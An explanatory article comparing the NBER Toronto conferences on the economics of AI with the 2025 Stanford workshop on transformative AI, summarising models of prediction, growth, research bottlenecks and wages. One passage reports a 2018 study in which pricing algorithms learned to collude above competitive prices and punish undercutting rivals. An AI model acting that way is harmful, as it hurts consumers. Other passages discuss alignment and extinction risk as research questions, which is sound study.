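# The NBER workshop on transformative AI and the NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conferences compared

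## What are the two NBER events, and how are they connected?

The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) is an American organisation through which academic economists circulate working papers, meet at conferences and publish the proceedings. Since 2017 it has held a yearly conference on the economics of artificial intelligence (AI), the Toronto series. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb of the University of Toronto founded the series. In September 2025 the NBER also held a workshop at Stanford University on "transformative" AI, meaning AI capable enough to change the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Agrawal also organised the workshop, with Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia.

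Both events follow NBER rules. Attendance is by invitation from the organisers, even when anyone may submit a paper. NBER guidelines also bar policy recommendations from its books. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek cite these guidelines in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, where they promise policy frameworks but no recommendations. In a chapter, an author can analyse what a given tax would do in an economy with very little human labour, but cannot urge a government to adopt it.

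### The terms

A general purpose technology is one that spreads through many industries while it keeps improving. In the *Introduction* to the book of the first Toronto conference, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb take this definition from Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg and illustrate it with the electric motor. Motors cut energy costs, but most of the productivity gain came later, from the freedom to design and locate factories differently.

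Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labour and capital. It rises when an economy produces more with the same workers and machines, and economists usually treat it as the measure of technical progress.

"Prediction machine" is shorthand for AI seen as a technology that makes prediction cheaper. Prediction here means, in the statistical sense, using known information to fill in missing information. For example, a bank can use data on past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay.

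Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that equals or exceeds human ability across virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is defined instead by its effect on the economy, and it has been hard to set a numerical threshold for it. In a 2024 draft of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal started from an older definition by Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy: AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. They listed indicators to watch, from wages to interest rates, but doubted that any one of them would mark a sharp boundary. They also cited thresholds other people had proposed, including growth in real output of at least 30% a year, roughly ten times the average of the industrial age.

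*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025), the three organisers' finished agenda, sets a lower threshold. According to a blog post by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), it counts AI as transformative if the technology raises the growth of total factor productivity to at least 3 to 5 times its historical average. If that average were 1% a year, the threshold would be 3 to 5%, and productivity would double in about 14 to 23 years instead of 70. An economy whose output grew at 30% a year would double in under three years. Although one threshold concerns productivity and the other total output, they clearly describe very different rates of economic change, and people who argue about "transformative AI" may mean either.

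An economy could reach the productivity threshold without AGI, and AGI could arrive without the economy reaching it if slow or scarce tasks held everything else back. The Stanford organisers asked their authors to assume the capability and work out its economic effect.

### The two events side by side

The details below come mainly from the NBER's Toronto programmes for 2017, 2018 and 2024, its call for papers for 2026 and its page for the Stanford workshop.

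| | Toronto series | Stanford workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First meeting 13–14 September 2017; tenth scheduled for 23–24 September 2026 | 18–19 September 2025 |
| Place | Toronto (on Zoom in 2020) | Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research |
| Organisers | Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb; Catherine Tucker of MIT since 2018 | Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek |
| Funders | Chiefly the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation; others in some years, including the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (2017) and Microsoft GitHub (2023) | Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft |
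| Choice of papers | 2017: invited authors, each with a topic. 2026: open call for completed papers | Invited authors, each with an area and all with the same starting assumption |
| Session format | 20 minutes for the author, 10 for a discussant, 15 for questions (2024) | 20 minutes for the author, 10 for a discussant, 20 for questions |
| Books | Include *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: An Agenda* (2019) and *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) | *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026) |

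The Stanford event has two names. The NBER lists it as a workshop, while the editors of its book call it a conference.

### How the form changed

The organisers began their invitation to the first Toronto meeting by imagining that leading economists had met in 1995, just before the internet began to transform industries, to decide what their profession should study. They proposed to do the same for AI, with 30 leading economists and a horizon of 20 years. Everyone who accepted wrote on a specific topic within their expertise, and every paper had a discussant, a second economist who comments on it in front of the audience.

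The 2017 programme had fourteen papers over two days, nearly all in 45-minute slots. Several titles just name a subject, such as "Privacy", "Trade", "Market Design" and "Income Distribution". Three well-known AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, spoke on the dinner panel on the first evening, where the economists could learn what the technology did then and what it might do next.

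Agrawal and colleagues describe a meeting about work still to be done, where people could speculate as long as their speculation was informed. They were similarly flexible with the book, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), hereafter the 2019 volume. Some discussants wrote about the paper they were discussing, while others strayed far from it. The editors also included a few papers that had not been presented in Toronto.

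That format changed in later years. The 2018 programme still had broad talks, such as Jason Furman's "A.I. Policy Considerations", but it also had sessions that combined several narrower papers. One paper was about using machine learning to select company directors, and another was about how algorithms affect judges' discretion. The third meeting, on 26–27 September 2019, covered nine fields of economics, from macroeconomics and labour to finance and health, by one organiser's count on the blog Digitopoly (2019). The organisers moved the conference to Zoom in 2020, and in 2023 it lasted one day.

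By 2024 the conference again ran over two days, from noon on the first to noon on the second, with seven research papers, half as many as in 2017. The subject that year was political economy. Topics included how automation affects workers' political preferences, the regulation of algorithmic decisions, and AI's part in nation building. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS spoke on power in the age of AI, and Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, gave the keynote. The four organisers then introduced a book on the theme, *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

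The series began as a gathering of invited guests, but the 2026 conference had a call for papers that was open to researchers without an NBER affiliation and people early in their careers. Its theme was the creation, use and regulation of AI in China and how it compares with the rest of the world. Completed papers were due by 4 June, and a paper already accepted by a journal and due out before the conference was not eligible. The organisers would also consider overviews that offer a research agenda, a feature of the 2017 conference.

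The Stanford workshop returned to the earlier format. Its organisers commissioned the papers, assigned each author or team an area and encouraged speculation. They later described the assignment as "deliberately ambitious and provocative". Sessions were five minutes longer than in Toronto in 2024, and the extra time went to audience questions. The book, hereafter the Transformative AI volume, contains sixteen studies, and its table of contents lists discussants' comments alongside the papers, much as in the 2019 volume.

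The Stanford workshop is closer in form to the first Toronto meeting, in 2017, than to the later ones. But the 2017 guests could assume whatever they liked about the future of AI, and the meeting was meant to find out which questions mattered. At Stanford everyone started from one premise, and the organisers had drafted the list of questions the year before.

### From Asilomar to Stanford

That list came out of an earlier, smaller workshop on the economics of transformative AI, held at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues thank its participants in their draft white paper, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab funded and supported. The shift towards transformative AI therefore developed at least partly outside the NBER.

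They argued for hurrying partly because of forecasts. In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, was that a general AI system able to outperform most people at a broad set of cognitive and physical tasks would arrive in 2062. Two years before the draft, the median was 2042, and by the time they wrote, it was 2032. Forecasts that move by thirty years in about four are weak evidence for any particular date, but the argument does not depend on one. They expected change to come slowly at first and then suddenly, so economists who waited for the finished technology would have their answers too late to be useful. Korinek makes a similar case in an NBER summary of his research, arguing that the predictions are deeply uncertain but the consequences would be so large that economists ought to analyse them anyway.

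The draft sorted its questions into nine areas, which became nine "Grand Challenges" in the published agenda. Economists have long studied the first three: growth, innovation and the distribution of income. The other six are who holds the power to decide, how AI alters economic relations between countries, how information spreads, how dangerous the technology is, how well people live, and how the economy gets through the change. A version of the agenda has since appeared in the computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, so it was meant for more than economists. The 2019 volume had no separate heading for safety. Its four themes were AI as a general purpose technology; growth, jobs and inequality; machine learning and regulation; and the effect of AI on economic research itself.

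The three economists who wrote the agenda also organised the Stanford event. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports that one of them, Korinek, switched from studying financial crises to AI in 2015 and is now leading research at Anthropic, one of the companies trying to build such systems.

### One initiative, many of the same people

The two events are formally linked through the NBER's initiative on digital economics. Shane Greenstein founded the initiative with Sloan Foundation money, and under its earlier name, the Economics Digitization Initiative, it helped pay for the first Toronto conference. Tucker later led the NBER's digitization group and Goldfarb its AI group. The Sloan Foundation then backed a plan to merge the two groups into one programme, with meetings in San Francisco each spring and Toronto each autumn. Tucker and Goldfarb now lead the combined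 initiative, which Agrawal and colleagues credit with supporting both the Stanford workshop and its book.

The Stanford workshop used money from that same Sloan grant, as did a meeting on digital economics and AI in February 2025. The plan for the grant lists three subjects: digital technology and the nature of work, the political economy of digital technology, and the relation between competition and innovation. Since human-level AI is not on the list, the idea for the workshop probably came from its organisers and not from the foundation.

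The two events overlap even more in people than in funding. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek all presented papers in Toronto in 2017. Brynjolfsson also ran the NBER's 2023 summer meeting on digital economics and AI with Goldfarb and Tucker. Gans and Goldfarb, who did not organise the Stanford workshop, wrote the opening chapter of its book with Agrawal. Of the sixteen studies in that book, at least twelve have an author who spoke or served as a discussant at one of the first two Toronto meetings. These authors include Susan Athey, Joseph Stiglitz, Benjamin Jones and Betsey Stevenson, who took part in 2017, and Gillian Hadfield, Pascual Restrepo and Sendhil Mullainathan, who took part in 2018.

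The organisers stressed the continuity between the two events. At the start of the workshop, Agrawal read passages from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's 2017 talk in Toronto, which appears at the end of the 2019 volume. The editors also present their own book as building on the 2019 volume.

### What happened to the Toronto series

The workshop did not replace the Toronto series. The NBER announced the "10th annual" conference for 23–24 September 2026, with the same four organisers and Sloan funding. No published account has been found to confirm that the meeting went as planned.

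If 2019 was the third conference and there has been one every year since, 2024 was the eighth and 2025 the ninth. It is unclear which event the NBER counts as the ninth, because no announcement of a 2025 Toronto conference has turned up. The Stanford workshop is an obvious candidate. It was held in the same week of September as the previous year's Toronto meeting, and it was funded by the grant whose plan included a Toronto meeting every autumn. If the NBER does count it, the workshop was officially part of the older series, despite its different city and name. This is a guess based on dates and funding, though, and there may have been a separate Toronto meeting that left little trace.

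No second workshop on transformative AI appears to have been held or announced so far. The closest thing to a successor is a one-day conference on *AI and Economic Measurement*, which Brynjolfsson and Karen Dynan organised in the same Stanford conference centre on 7 May 2026. A chapter by Diane Coyle and John Poquiz in the Transformative AI volume also covers measurement, arguing that gross domestic product misses much of what AI changes.

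## How did the Toronto conferences treat AI, and how much did they say about human-level AI?

Most of the economists at the first Toronto conference wrote about machine learning, the branch of statistics behind the AI of 2017. The three founders of the series gave the simplest economic account of it, arguing that if AI is a prediction machine, economists should ask how it affects the other inputs to a decision.

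### AI as cheaper prediction

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb 2019) starts with a person choosing between a safe action, which has the same payoff in every state of the world, and a risky action, whose payoff depends on the state. Textbook decision theory assumes that the person knows every payoff and is uncertain only about the state. Agrawal and colleagues drop the assumption that the payoffs are known. In their model, a prediction identifies the state, while judgment is the separate and costly work of finding out the risky action's payoff in that state.

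They give the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a credit card transaction. Software can estimate the probability of fraud, but someone still has to work out how much it costs the bank to refuse an honest customer or approve a fraudulent charge, which they treat as a matter of human understanding.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two work together. Suppose two states are equally likely. The risky action pays 10 in one and loses 12 in the other, and the safe action pays 0. Without a prediction, the risky action pays 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1 on average, so the safe action is the better choice.

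With a signal that is right 80% of the time, the risky action pays 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6 on average when the signal indicates the good state. When it indicates the bad state, the decision-maker takes the safe action. Each happens half the time, so the signal is worth 2.8. A perfect signal is worth 5. A signal that is right less than about 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the risky action would lose money on average even when the signal indicated the good state.

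All this assumes that the decision-maker knows which state brings the gain. If nobody knows, even a perfect prediction doesn't help, because someone who learns that state 1 has arrived still faces even odds of gaining 10 or losing 12, and so still chooses the safe option.

In the model itself, the risky action may also pay off in both states or in neither, so judgment can be useful without prediction. If the action has an even chance of a gain in each state, it pays 10 in both states a quarter of the time. A decision-maker who could find this out for free would take the risk in those cases without any prediction, and would average 2.5 over all cases. Adding perfect prediction raises the average to 5.

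Judgment takes time, though, and its difficulty determines whether prediction makes it more valuable. If judgment is so slow that nobody bothers with it, predictions are useless too. If it is moderately hard, the two are complements, so improving one raises the value of the other. If judgment is very quick, people without a prediction have time to think through both states, and a prediction only saves them from thinking about the one that never arises. Better judgment then lowers the value of prediction. In their conclusion, Agrawal and colleagues say only that the two are generally complements as long as judgment is not too difficult. The exception for very easy judgment comes from their formal proof.

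They also extend the model to many possible situations and find that better AI, by itself, increases the human work in a task. In common situations people already know the right action and can program it into a machine, which is why self-driving cars are possible. In the rarest situations nobody can predict what will happen, so the best policy is a default rule, which a machine can also follow. Human judgment matters in between, where AI can predict the situation but nobody has yet worked out how to respond. Better AI enlarges this middle group, though it may also give firms a reason to study how people judge these cases and then automate them.

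Agrawal and colleagues use radiology as a test case. Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that it was no longer worth training radiologists. They argue that software that reads scans better would lead to fewer invasive examinations, because doctors could be more confident in deciding not to do one. Someone, though not necessarily a radiologist, would still have to weigh the harm of a needless biopsy against that of a missed cancer.

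The model has little bearing on human-level AI because the authors assume, in a footnote, that only humans can do judgment. They defended this as a description of the technology at the time. They wrote that an AI had no way to work out what people value outside simple experiments in closed settings.

### Slow productivity growth and new tasks

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, asked why impressive AI software had so little visible effect on the economy. By 2017 the best programs labelled a standard set of photographs with fewer errors than people did. Yet American labour productivity grew by only 1.3% a year from 2005 to 2016, down from 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. Growth also slowed in 28 of 29 other countries.

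They considered four explanations. The hopes might be false, as was the hope that nuclear power would be too cheap to meter. The statistics might miss the benefits of free digital services, but earlier statistics also missed a good deal. A few firms might be spending heavily to win gains from one another, as in online advertising and automated trading. They preferred the fourth explanation, that the full gains would come only after firms had reorganised, trained people and invented new processes, as with the electric motor.

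This preparation is expensive. The three economists put the intangible investments of the previous computer wave at about ten times the spending on hardware, in a passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote in their introduction to the 2019 volume. The argument is plausible but hard to test while the delay lasts, because growth would also be slow if the hopes were false.

The 2017 debate about productivity also involved small numbers by the standards of the Stanford workshop. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the Congressional Budget Office had just cut its ten-year forecast of American labour productivity growth from 1.8% to 1.5% a year, a change equivalent to almost $600 billion of output.

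The best-known 2017 work on jobs came from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who divide production into tasks. As Agrawal and colleagues summarise their chapter, automation has a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from workers and labour's share of income falls. Higher productivity and more investment raise demand for labour again, but the reinstatement effect, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, offsets displacement more strongly. Workers may need new skills for those tasks, so the adjustment can be slow and painful even if the eventual outcome is good.

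At the 2018 conference, Acemoglu and Restrepo presented data on the slower growth of employment in the United States over the previous three decades. According to the NBER abstract, they attributed the slowdown to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, weaker reinstatement, and slower productivity growth. The balance between displacement and reinstatement had therefore shifted against workers before modern AI had spread far.

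Here too, the optimistic part depends on tasks that only people can do. Agrawal and colleagues point out that Acemoglu and Restrepo, in a related paper, make the "natural assumption" that only labour can perform newly created tasks, since these are more complex than the old ones. An AI that could do a new task as soon as someone thought of it would remove the reinstatement effect.

### Human-level AI in 2017

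Most of the 2019 volume has an incremental agenda. Agrawal and colleagues write that most chapters treat AI as a prediction technology and that none focuses on superintelligence, though several touch on it. They add that its consequences are worth exploring whether it arrives soon, in a thousand years or never. Discussion at the meeting seems to have gone further than the book. The economist Patrick Francois recalled that many conversations there centred on the possibility that people would no longer be better than machines at anything.

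The most thorough treatment is *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones. They begin by describing AI as the latest stage in 200 years of automation. In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. The share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of national income, because automated goods become so cheap that most spending goes on goods that haven't been automated.

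They then ask what it would take for growth to explode, and distinguish two cases. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. This can happen if machines perform every task in producing goods while technology continues to improve. In a Type II explosion output becomes infinite in finite time, which can happen if machines also produce all the new ideas. A simplified version of the second case is

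dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

where A is the stock of ideas and φ measures how far existing ideas speed up the discovery of new ones. If φ is positive, A passes every finite value before the date 1/(φA₀^φ), where A₀ is the starting stock. If φ is negative, growth slows as ideas accumulate.

Full automation is not even necessary in every version. If tasks can replace one another fairly easily, automating half of them can be enough, given suitable values for the other parameters. (The published proof of this result has a mistake in its last step, as Charles Jones notes on an annotated copy. Phil Trammell supplied a correct proof, and Jones has since linked to another by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.)

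Aghion and colleagues spend as much effort on what could prevent an explosion as on what could cause one. They suggest that good ideas may be running out, and cite evidence that innovation has been getting harder, which fits a low φ. An AI might absorb far more existing knowledge than any human researcher could, but they argue that this would not change how many good ideas are left to find.

Their other main objection is a form of Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slow-improving sectors to take up a growing share of the economy. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while the laws of physics limit how efficient a power plant can be. If production needs both, the power plant limits how fast output can grow. Suppose a product takes an hour to design and an hour to assemble. If AI makes the design instantaneous, a worker can make only twice as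 many products. Output therefore can't become infinite, but it could still rise a hundredfold if AI did 99% of the work instantly. Jones has since repeated the argument about "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future*, while calling it distinctly possible that growth will accelerate.

Joseph Stiglitz and Anton Korinek wrote mainly about how innovation can enrich innovators and lower the demand for some kinds of labour, and about remedies such as taxes or shorter patents. Their chapter ends with a more speculative discussion of "super-human artificial intelligence", which, according to Agrawal and colleagues, Stiglitz and Korinek thought likely to increase inequality further.

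Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, also begins with inequality. He imagines machines that do everything better than people, including inventing better machines. Capitalist societies let inventors grow rich because the prospect encourages invention. Once machines do the inventing, that reason disappears, and society could share out the income from them without reducing future growth. Francois doubts that the owners would agree. He also thinks that countries that led the AI race by taxing innovators lightly might be badly placed to start taxing them heavily.

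He then asked who would decide what the machines pursue. Suppose that in 2035 a society programs its machines to maximise human welfare, but by 2050 its citizens care as much about other mammals. Machines that still follow the 2035 goal cannot decide to replace it, so people would have to find out what the machines are doing, explain it to voters and settle on a new goal. Francois expected this political work to occupy a great many people, especially in societies that give everyone a say.

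Daniel Kahneman disagreed that any of this must stay with humans. In *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"* (Kahneman 2019), he said that the brain is a computer with no magic in it, and that it was premature to set limits on a field whose recent advances were about eight years old. He also directly challenged the prediction and judgment model. He used the term "evaluation" for what the model calls judgment, and saw no reason to reserve it for people.

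He argued that human judgment is noisy, in that people shown the same thing twice often respond differently. A program that observed someone's choices could learn that person's preferences and apply them consistently, and so choose better on the person's behalf. As evidence, he cited research showing that a simple equation that imitates a clinician's judgments predicts outcomes better than the clinician does.

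The clinical evidence supports only part of this. It shows that consistency improves predictions when they can be checked against an outcome. What a person ought to value can't be checked that way, and Kahneman's program would still have to learn it from a human. His argument also concerns one person's choices, whereas Francois was writing about what a whole society wants. On that question Francois relied on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no voting rule can combine people's rankings into a social ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions.

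Kahneman ended his 2017 talk by saying that there is not much people can do that computers will not eventually be programmed to do. He was an outsider, and he cheerfully admitted that he had not understood most of the previous day's talks. In 2025, Agrawal read from the same talk to introduce a meeting at Stanford where everyone had to assume something very close to Kahneman's claim.

### From pricing software to extinction risk

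The later programmes mixed studies of existing software with a few papers about much more powerful systems. A 2018 paper by Emilio Calvano and three co-authors belongs to the first group. People at the 2017 conference had dismissed collusion between pricing algorithms as "economist catnip", fun to think about but probably not very important. Calvano and his co-authors had learning algorithms compete on price in a simulated market. The algorithms started with no information about the market and no instructions to cooperate. According to the NBER abstract, they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they kept prices up by punishing any rival that undercut them. The result held across different numbers of firms, costs and levels of demand. The simulation could not show how often real sellers' software does the same.

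At the same meeting, Korinek presented a model that treats humans and AI agents alike, as entities that use up scarce resources and supply work. In several of his scenarios, competition from machines eventually leaves humans with less. At the extreme, machines produce and consume everything, and the economy keeps going without human customers. Gillian Hadfield compared AI alignment, the problem of getting AI to pursue what people intend, with writing contracts. No contract covers every case, and people fill the gaps from law and culture, so Hadfield proposed research on building AI that can do the same. Both talks would have suited the Stanford workshop seven years later.

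Francois observed at the 2019 meeting that the task model had become the standard way to study AI and jobs. Timothy Bresnahan objected that it misses the bigger picture. The organiser who wrote up the discussion on Digitopoly concluded that the model helps explain the demand for labour but does little to explain competition between whole systems of production. A firm that redesigns its business around AI may drive out a rival without replacing workers' tasks one by one.

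The 2023 conference was the first in the series after the release of ChatGPT. The programme (NBER, *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2023) lists Charles Jones's "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" as the first research paper, with Gans as discussant. The choice between faster growth and lower existential risk depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

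A hypothetical gamble shows why. Suppose AI will either multiply everyone's consumption by ten or kill everyone, and people now value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. The table gives the highest risk of extinction they should accept.

| How well-being rises with consumption | Tenfold consumption | Hundredfold consumption | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling adds the same amount | 28% | 43% | Close to 100% |
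| Each doubling adds half as much as the last | 13% | 14% | 14% |

In the first row, a large enough gain justifies almost any risk. In the second, the total benefit from all future doublings of wealth is limited, so beyond a certain point more wealth hardly matters. Neither row is obviously wrong as a description of people, so economists who agreed completely about the technology could still disagree about whether to build it.

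Longer lives would change the calculation, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does. If AI doubled people's remaining years, someone who cared only about their own lifetime would accept a risk of up to 50% for that benefit alone, in every row of the table.

Another 2023 paper, "GPTs are GPTs", kept to the older agenda. The title is a pun meaning that generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, are general purpose technologies. Tyna Eloundou and Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania studied the potential effect of these models on the labour market. The discussant was Bresnahan, who had helped to define general purpose technologies. The rest of the day was closer to the 2018 conference, with papers on Zillow's house price estimates, privacy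 and search suggestions.

In 2017 Francois remarked that the conference had no session on the political economy of AI, which became the theme of the whole 2024 meeting. Besides the papers on workers' politics and on regulation, the 2024 NBER programme included one by Martin Beraja and Noam Yuchtman on innovation when property rights are in dispute. Some of these subjects are close to Francois's questions about ownership and control. But his questions were about machines that surpass people at everything, and human-level AI does not appear in any title on the 2024 programme.

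## What changed when economists were asked to assume transformative AI?

Brynjolfsson opened the Stanford workshop by asking the authors to "suspend disbelief" about the AI that might arrive in the next few years. One way he described it was as a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In the introduction to the Transformative AI volume, Agrawal and colleagues explain that this means millions of systems that match or surpass the brightest people in virtually every cognitive field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than any human. The authors had to assume such a technology and work out what it would mean for their own area.

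Several of the 2017 results depended on something only people could do, such as judgment in the prediction machine model or new tasks in Acemoglu and Restrepo's work. An author who accepts the Stanford premise can't assume that such work exists. If people still have jobs in the model, the author has to explain why, for example by pointing to the cost of using a machine instead.

The premise doesn't specify how likely this kind of AI is or when it might arrive. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance this century can accept a model in which wages stop growing after AGI and still expect wages to keep rising. The editors call it a "non-zero probability scenario", which could describe even a very unlikely event. The authors also added different details to the premise, so their conclusions do not all apply to the same scenario.

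### Geniuses on demand

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, take Amodei's phrase most literally. They divide knowledge workers into routine workers and geniuses. Routine workers extrapolate from what people already know, like a junior doctor applying a standard diagnosis. Geniuses work out the answer from scratch, like a specialist with a very unusual patient. A manager decides who gets which question.

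In the model, questions lie along a line and only one of them has a known answer. Extrapolating from that answer gets less reliable with distance. A routine worker's answer at distance d is worth 1 − d/q, and beyond distance q it is better not to answer. A genius always finds the right answer, but more distant questions take more effort, so the net value is 1 − ηd², where η measures how hard new knowledge is to produce. The table uses the invented values q = 0.25 and η = 2.

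| Distance from the known answer | Value of a routine worker | Value of a genius | Gain from using a genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The gain peaks at 0.25, where routine workers have just stopped being useful and a genius can still find the answer fairly easily. A manager with few geniuses should therefore assign them to questions at the edge of existing knowledge and leave the most distant questions unanswered.

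Once AI geniuses become available, the manager still assigns the same questions to geniuses in the short run. AI takes over many of these questions, and human geniuses move to the ones furthest from existing knowledge, where their advantage over AI is greatest. In the long run, the manager gives AI ordinary questions too. If AI is nearly as efficient as a human genius, it may displace routine workers completely.

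The value of the extra geniuses depends on how many non-routine problems there are to solve. Most organisations have arranged their work so that such problems rarely come up. An insurer that rejects every non-standard application has little use for a genius until it starts accepting unusual cases. Similarly, the gains from the electric motor came after firms reorganised.

In the three economists' earlier model, AI supplied predictions and people supplied judgment, so better AI could make people more valuable. In this one, AI answers questions by itself and competes with people. Human geniuses keep the hardest questions only because the model assumes AI is less efficient than they are. Brynjolfsson had asked the authors to assume more capable AI than that. An unlimited supply of AI that was at least as good as the geniuses at every distance would take the hardest questions too.

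### Research with bottlenecks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asked how much all this intelligence would speed up research. Jones's answer depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how good it is at them, and how badly the remaining tasks hold everything up. In the model, progress is proportional to

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

where r is the output of each task and θ, which is negative, sets the strength of the bottlenecks. Jones mostly uses θ = −1. This corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, meaning that more of one task is a poor replacement for less of another. Progress is then the harmonic mean of the task outputs, which depends mostly on the smallest ones.

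If every task starts with an output of 1 and AI becomes infinitely fast at half of them, the harmonic mean of the outputs rises only to 2. If it becomes infinitely fast at 90% of them, the mean rises to 10. Jones (2026) used the first case in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, to illustrate that bottlenecks keep the overall gain finite even when AI is infinitely fast at some tasks.

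Those figures assume that the laboratory puts the same effort into each remaining task as before. In the paper's main results, the laboratory has a fixed budget and can move money to the remaining tasks. If half the budget used to go on tasks that are now free, the laboratory can double its effort on everything else, and progress rises fourfold instead of twofold. If the free tasks used to take 90% of the budget, progress rises a hundredfold instead of tenfold. In general, progress is multiplied by 1/(1 − s)², where s is the share of spending that used to go on the free tasks.

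Official figures suggest that about a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks this covers, research would progress 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third pays for telescopes, centrifuges and buildings, which intelligence does not replace. If AI can do only half of that third, research would progress 1.44 times as fast.

AI can achieve far more by taking over work that human researchers do now. If machines were infinitely capable, taking over a quarter of that work would make progress four times as fast, and taking over 90% would make it 225 times as fast. Jones counts AI as transformative if progress becomes ten times faster. The table shows how much machines must improve to reach that threshold if they initially do half of all research tasks. The first three rows are Jones's approximate results, and the last follows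 from the same formula.

| Share of human research tasks taken over | Required improvement in machine productivity |
|---|---|
| 50% | Not enough, however good the machines are |
| 60% | About 100 times |
| 80% | About 10 times |
| 100% | About 4 times |

A country of geniuses wouldn't be transformative in this sense if more than half of researchers' tasks had to be done outside a computer. Jones expects the effect to vary widely by field. Superintelligence could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but experiments would limit the speedup in drug development or particle physics.

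Much depends on θ. The best evidence is a 2019 study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which found a median estimate of about −1. But they inferred it from differences between the people on each team, and machines might combine differently. Jones also notes that computers now do about 10^17 times as many calculations per dollar as they did fifty years ago, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. This is good evidence that speeding up a few tasks doesn't speed up everything, but weaker evidence about AI that could take over the slow tasks themselves.

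Good ideas may also get harder to find, and slow-moving industries can hold back the whole economy even when others advance quickly. But the model holds the research budget fixed, and a richer economy could spend more on research. Jones notes that AI could matter a great deal without being transformative. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, instead of about 15 times.

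### Wages when computers can do all work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, made the stronger assumption that computers can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through the machines they control, and that the supply of computing power, or "compute", grows without limit. Compute is still finite at any moment, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. The economy can grow without more supplementary work, which the workshop draft called "accessory". Restrepo's examples include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics. All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because if some of it could be done only by people, extra compute would go to other work and add little. People may keep doing some supplementary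 work, because they do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

In the simplest case, where all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Workers then earn the value of the compute they save. If a year of someone's work can be replicated with $30,000 of compute, no employer will pay more than $30,000 for it. People in supplementary work that stays human earn less than the cost of replacing them.

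Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H). If H and Q are both 100, workers get half of all income. If Q grows to 10,000 while H stays at 100, they get about 1%, although their total wages are the same. The share tends to zero because compute keeps growing while the human contribution does not.

This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, about 10^21 for all existing computers, and up to 10^54 in the very long run. By these figures, eight billion brains still have thousands of times the computing power of all existing computers.

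Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way, they could earn what they earned before, so in an efficient economy they must be worth at least that much outside the zone. The argument applies to workers as a group, and some could still lose badly. It can fail if the zone has to compete with the AGI economy for land or other scarce resources.

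The path of wages also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is compute, automation spreads gradually and wages move smoothly. But if compute is plentiful and the limit is knowing how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly when someone finds out how.

In Restrepo's model, output grows faster than compute when AI also does science. If compute grew by 10% a year, for example, output might grow by 15%. There is no explosion like those Aghion and colleagues described, because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. If society instead spent a fixed share of its output on more compute, at a constant price, the same equations would produce infinite output in finite time.

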